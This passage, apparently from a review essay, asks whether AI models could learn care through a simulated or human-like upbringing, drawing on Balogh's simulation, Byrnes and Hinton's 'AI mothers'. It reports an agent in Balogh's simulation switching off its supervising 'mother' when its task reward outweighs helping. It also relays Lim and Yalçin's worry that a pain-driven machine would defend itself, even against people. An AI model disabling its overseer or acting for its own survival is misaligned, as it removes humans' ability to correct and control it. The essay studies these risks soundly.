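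The mother in Balogh's design tells the child which of its actions would hurt other people. She never comforts the child, though, and it has no distress for her to relieve. This is much closer to Hoffman's account of parental reasoning than to attachment theory. It is evidence that a network can learn rules about harm from a teacher, but not that it learns concern from being looked after.

When the mother corrected the child network's mistakes without stopping it, the child did not learn, because she was doing the work for it. A child network that had learned about Anna and Béla by name failed to help a newcomer, Cili, in a quarter to a third of cases. When Balogh designed the network to process everyone in the same way, what it had learned with two people carried over to 128. The child treated strangers like people it knew because of this design, and did not learn to do so by itself.

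The upbringing could also go wrong. Balogh gave neglecting a request an acceptability of 0.2 and allowed actions that scored at least 0.5. Suppose another voice keeps telling the child that everything is fine, which amounts to a score of 1. If this voice supplies a fraction *f* of what the child learns, its judgement of neglect becomes:

(1 − *f*) × 0.2 + *f* × 1

This reaches 0.5 when *f* is 0.375, so a child that takes three eighths of its lessons from a bad influence would come to treat neglect as acceptable, even if the mother was right every time.

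#### Raising a language model

Most of these agents are tiny compared with today's language models. *From Model Training to Model Raising* (2025) applies the idea of an upbringing to language models. It suggests rewriting a model's training text as the first-person experience of someone growing up, in a deliberate order, so that values are part of what the model learns from the start. It presents this as an idea to consider and reports no experiment.

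Such a model would read about being comforted without anyone comforting it. Reading might be enough to teach it what a comforter does if the imitation account is right, but on the regulation account it would do little unless the model had something like distress that the comfort could relieve.

### Would a loving upbringing be enough?

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that a loving upbringing would not by itself make an AI kind. In his account, people learn most of what they know, but older parts of the brain, such as the hypothalamus and brainstem, supply innate drives that determine what they find rewarding. A kind upbringing influences a child partly because company, approval and other people's feelings already matter to her. An AI without such drives could grow up in the same family and learn a great deal about how families work, but it might then use this knowledge to pursue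 whatever it wanted.

Balogh proves a narrow version of this point. If a learner's goal and the information it receives do not depend on what happens to other people, swapping the labels for help and harm changes nothing about how it learns. Balogh concludes that a learner can discover ways of helping by itself, but the need to help must come from outside its own goal. Balogh's simulation uses a fixed, built-in definition of harm. Balogh does not rule out that care could arise from richer training, or that what language models know about caring affects them.

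The evidence on children fits Byrnes's argument fairly well, since twin studies suggest that genes explain some of the differences in concern between children. But innate drives are not always enough. Harlow's isolated monkeys presumably had the usual drives, and many still attacked or ignored their infants. Foster care also seems to have made some boys from the Bucharest institutions less callous. Human concern most likely needs both a suitable starting point and at least some care. If so, it would be a mistake to copy only one and expect the human result.

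Even an engineer who could give a machine both vulnerability and a history of care might hesitate. Lim and Yalçin warn that a robot able to feel distress would be morally troubling to build, because its makers might be inflicting pain on it. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger has called for a moratorium until 2050 on research that risks creating machines that can suffer. Lim and Yalçin also worry that a machine driven to reduce its own pain has a survival instinct, and may try to get rid of whatever causes the pain, including people. This second worry applies to every design based on vulnerability. If the machine's coupling to others turned out weaker than its designers intended, they would have built an agent that defends itself and does not care about anyone else.

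#### Hinton's AI mothers

In August 2025, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, proposed a different family role for AI. "We need AI mothers rather than AI assistants," he told a conference, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *‘They’re going to be much smarter than us’*. Rogelberg (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*, explains why he called for "maternal instincts". Hinton expects AI to become more intelligent than people and to want more control, so he thinks people will not be able to dominate it. Fortune (2025) reports that the only case he could think of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one is a baby and its mother.

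Hinton wants AI to have the disposition of a carer, whereas most of the research on children concerns those who receive care. The two are connected, since every mother was once a child. Balogh objects that a machine has to be a child before it can be a mother. That is true of people, but Hinton calls the disposition an instinct, which suggests he would be content for engineers to build it in. In November 2025, when an interviewer asked whether anyone had started work on the idea, he answered "Not really".

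Mothers are also a less reassuring model than they may seem, because human parents care mostly for their own children, and some neglect or harm even those children. An AI would need to care about people who are not its offspring and do not resemble it.

Balogh's simulation has another weakness, because learning to care for others does not necessarily protect the teacher. In one version, the child could switch its mother off to stop her interrupting it. It did so whenever the reward for helping someone was less than about 82% of the reward per step from its own task. Its training had taught it not to neglect thirsty people, but had not taught it how to treat its mother. If humans bring up an AI, they will be in the mother's position before they are in the baby's.

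Even a reliable AI mother might not be good for us. Rousse discusses the writer Brian Christian's suggestion that training AI resembles raising a child, and that the roles may later reverse, with AI looking after people. Christian worries that such a carer could spoil us and make us passive. Rousse also draws on the psychologist Alison Gopnik, who holds that a good carer supports the other person's growing ability to run their own life. A human mother can expect her baby to grow up and need her less, but in Hinton's picture people would stay babies. An AI able to meet all their needs would sometimes have to hold back so that they could still look after themselves and each other.
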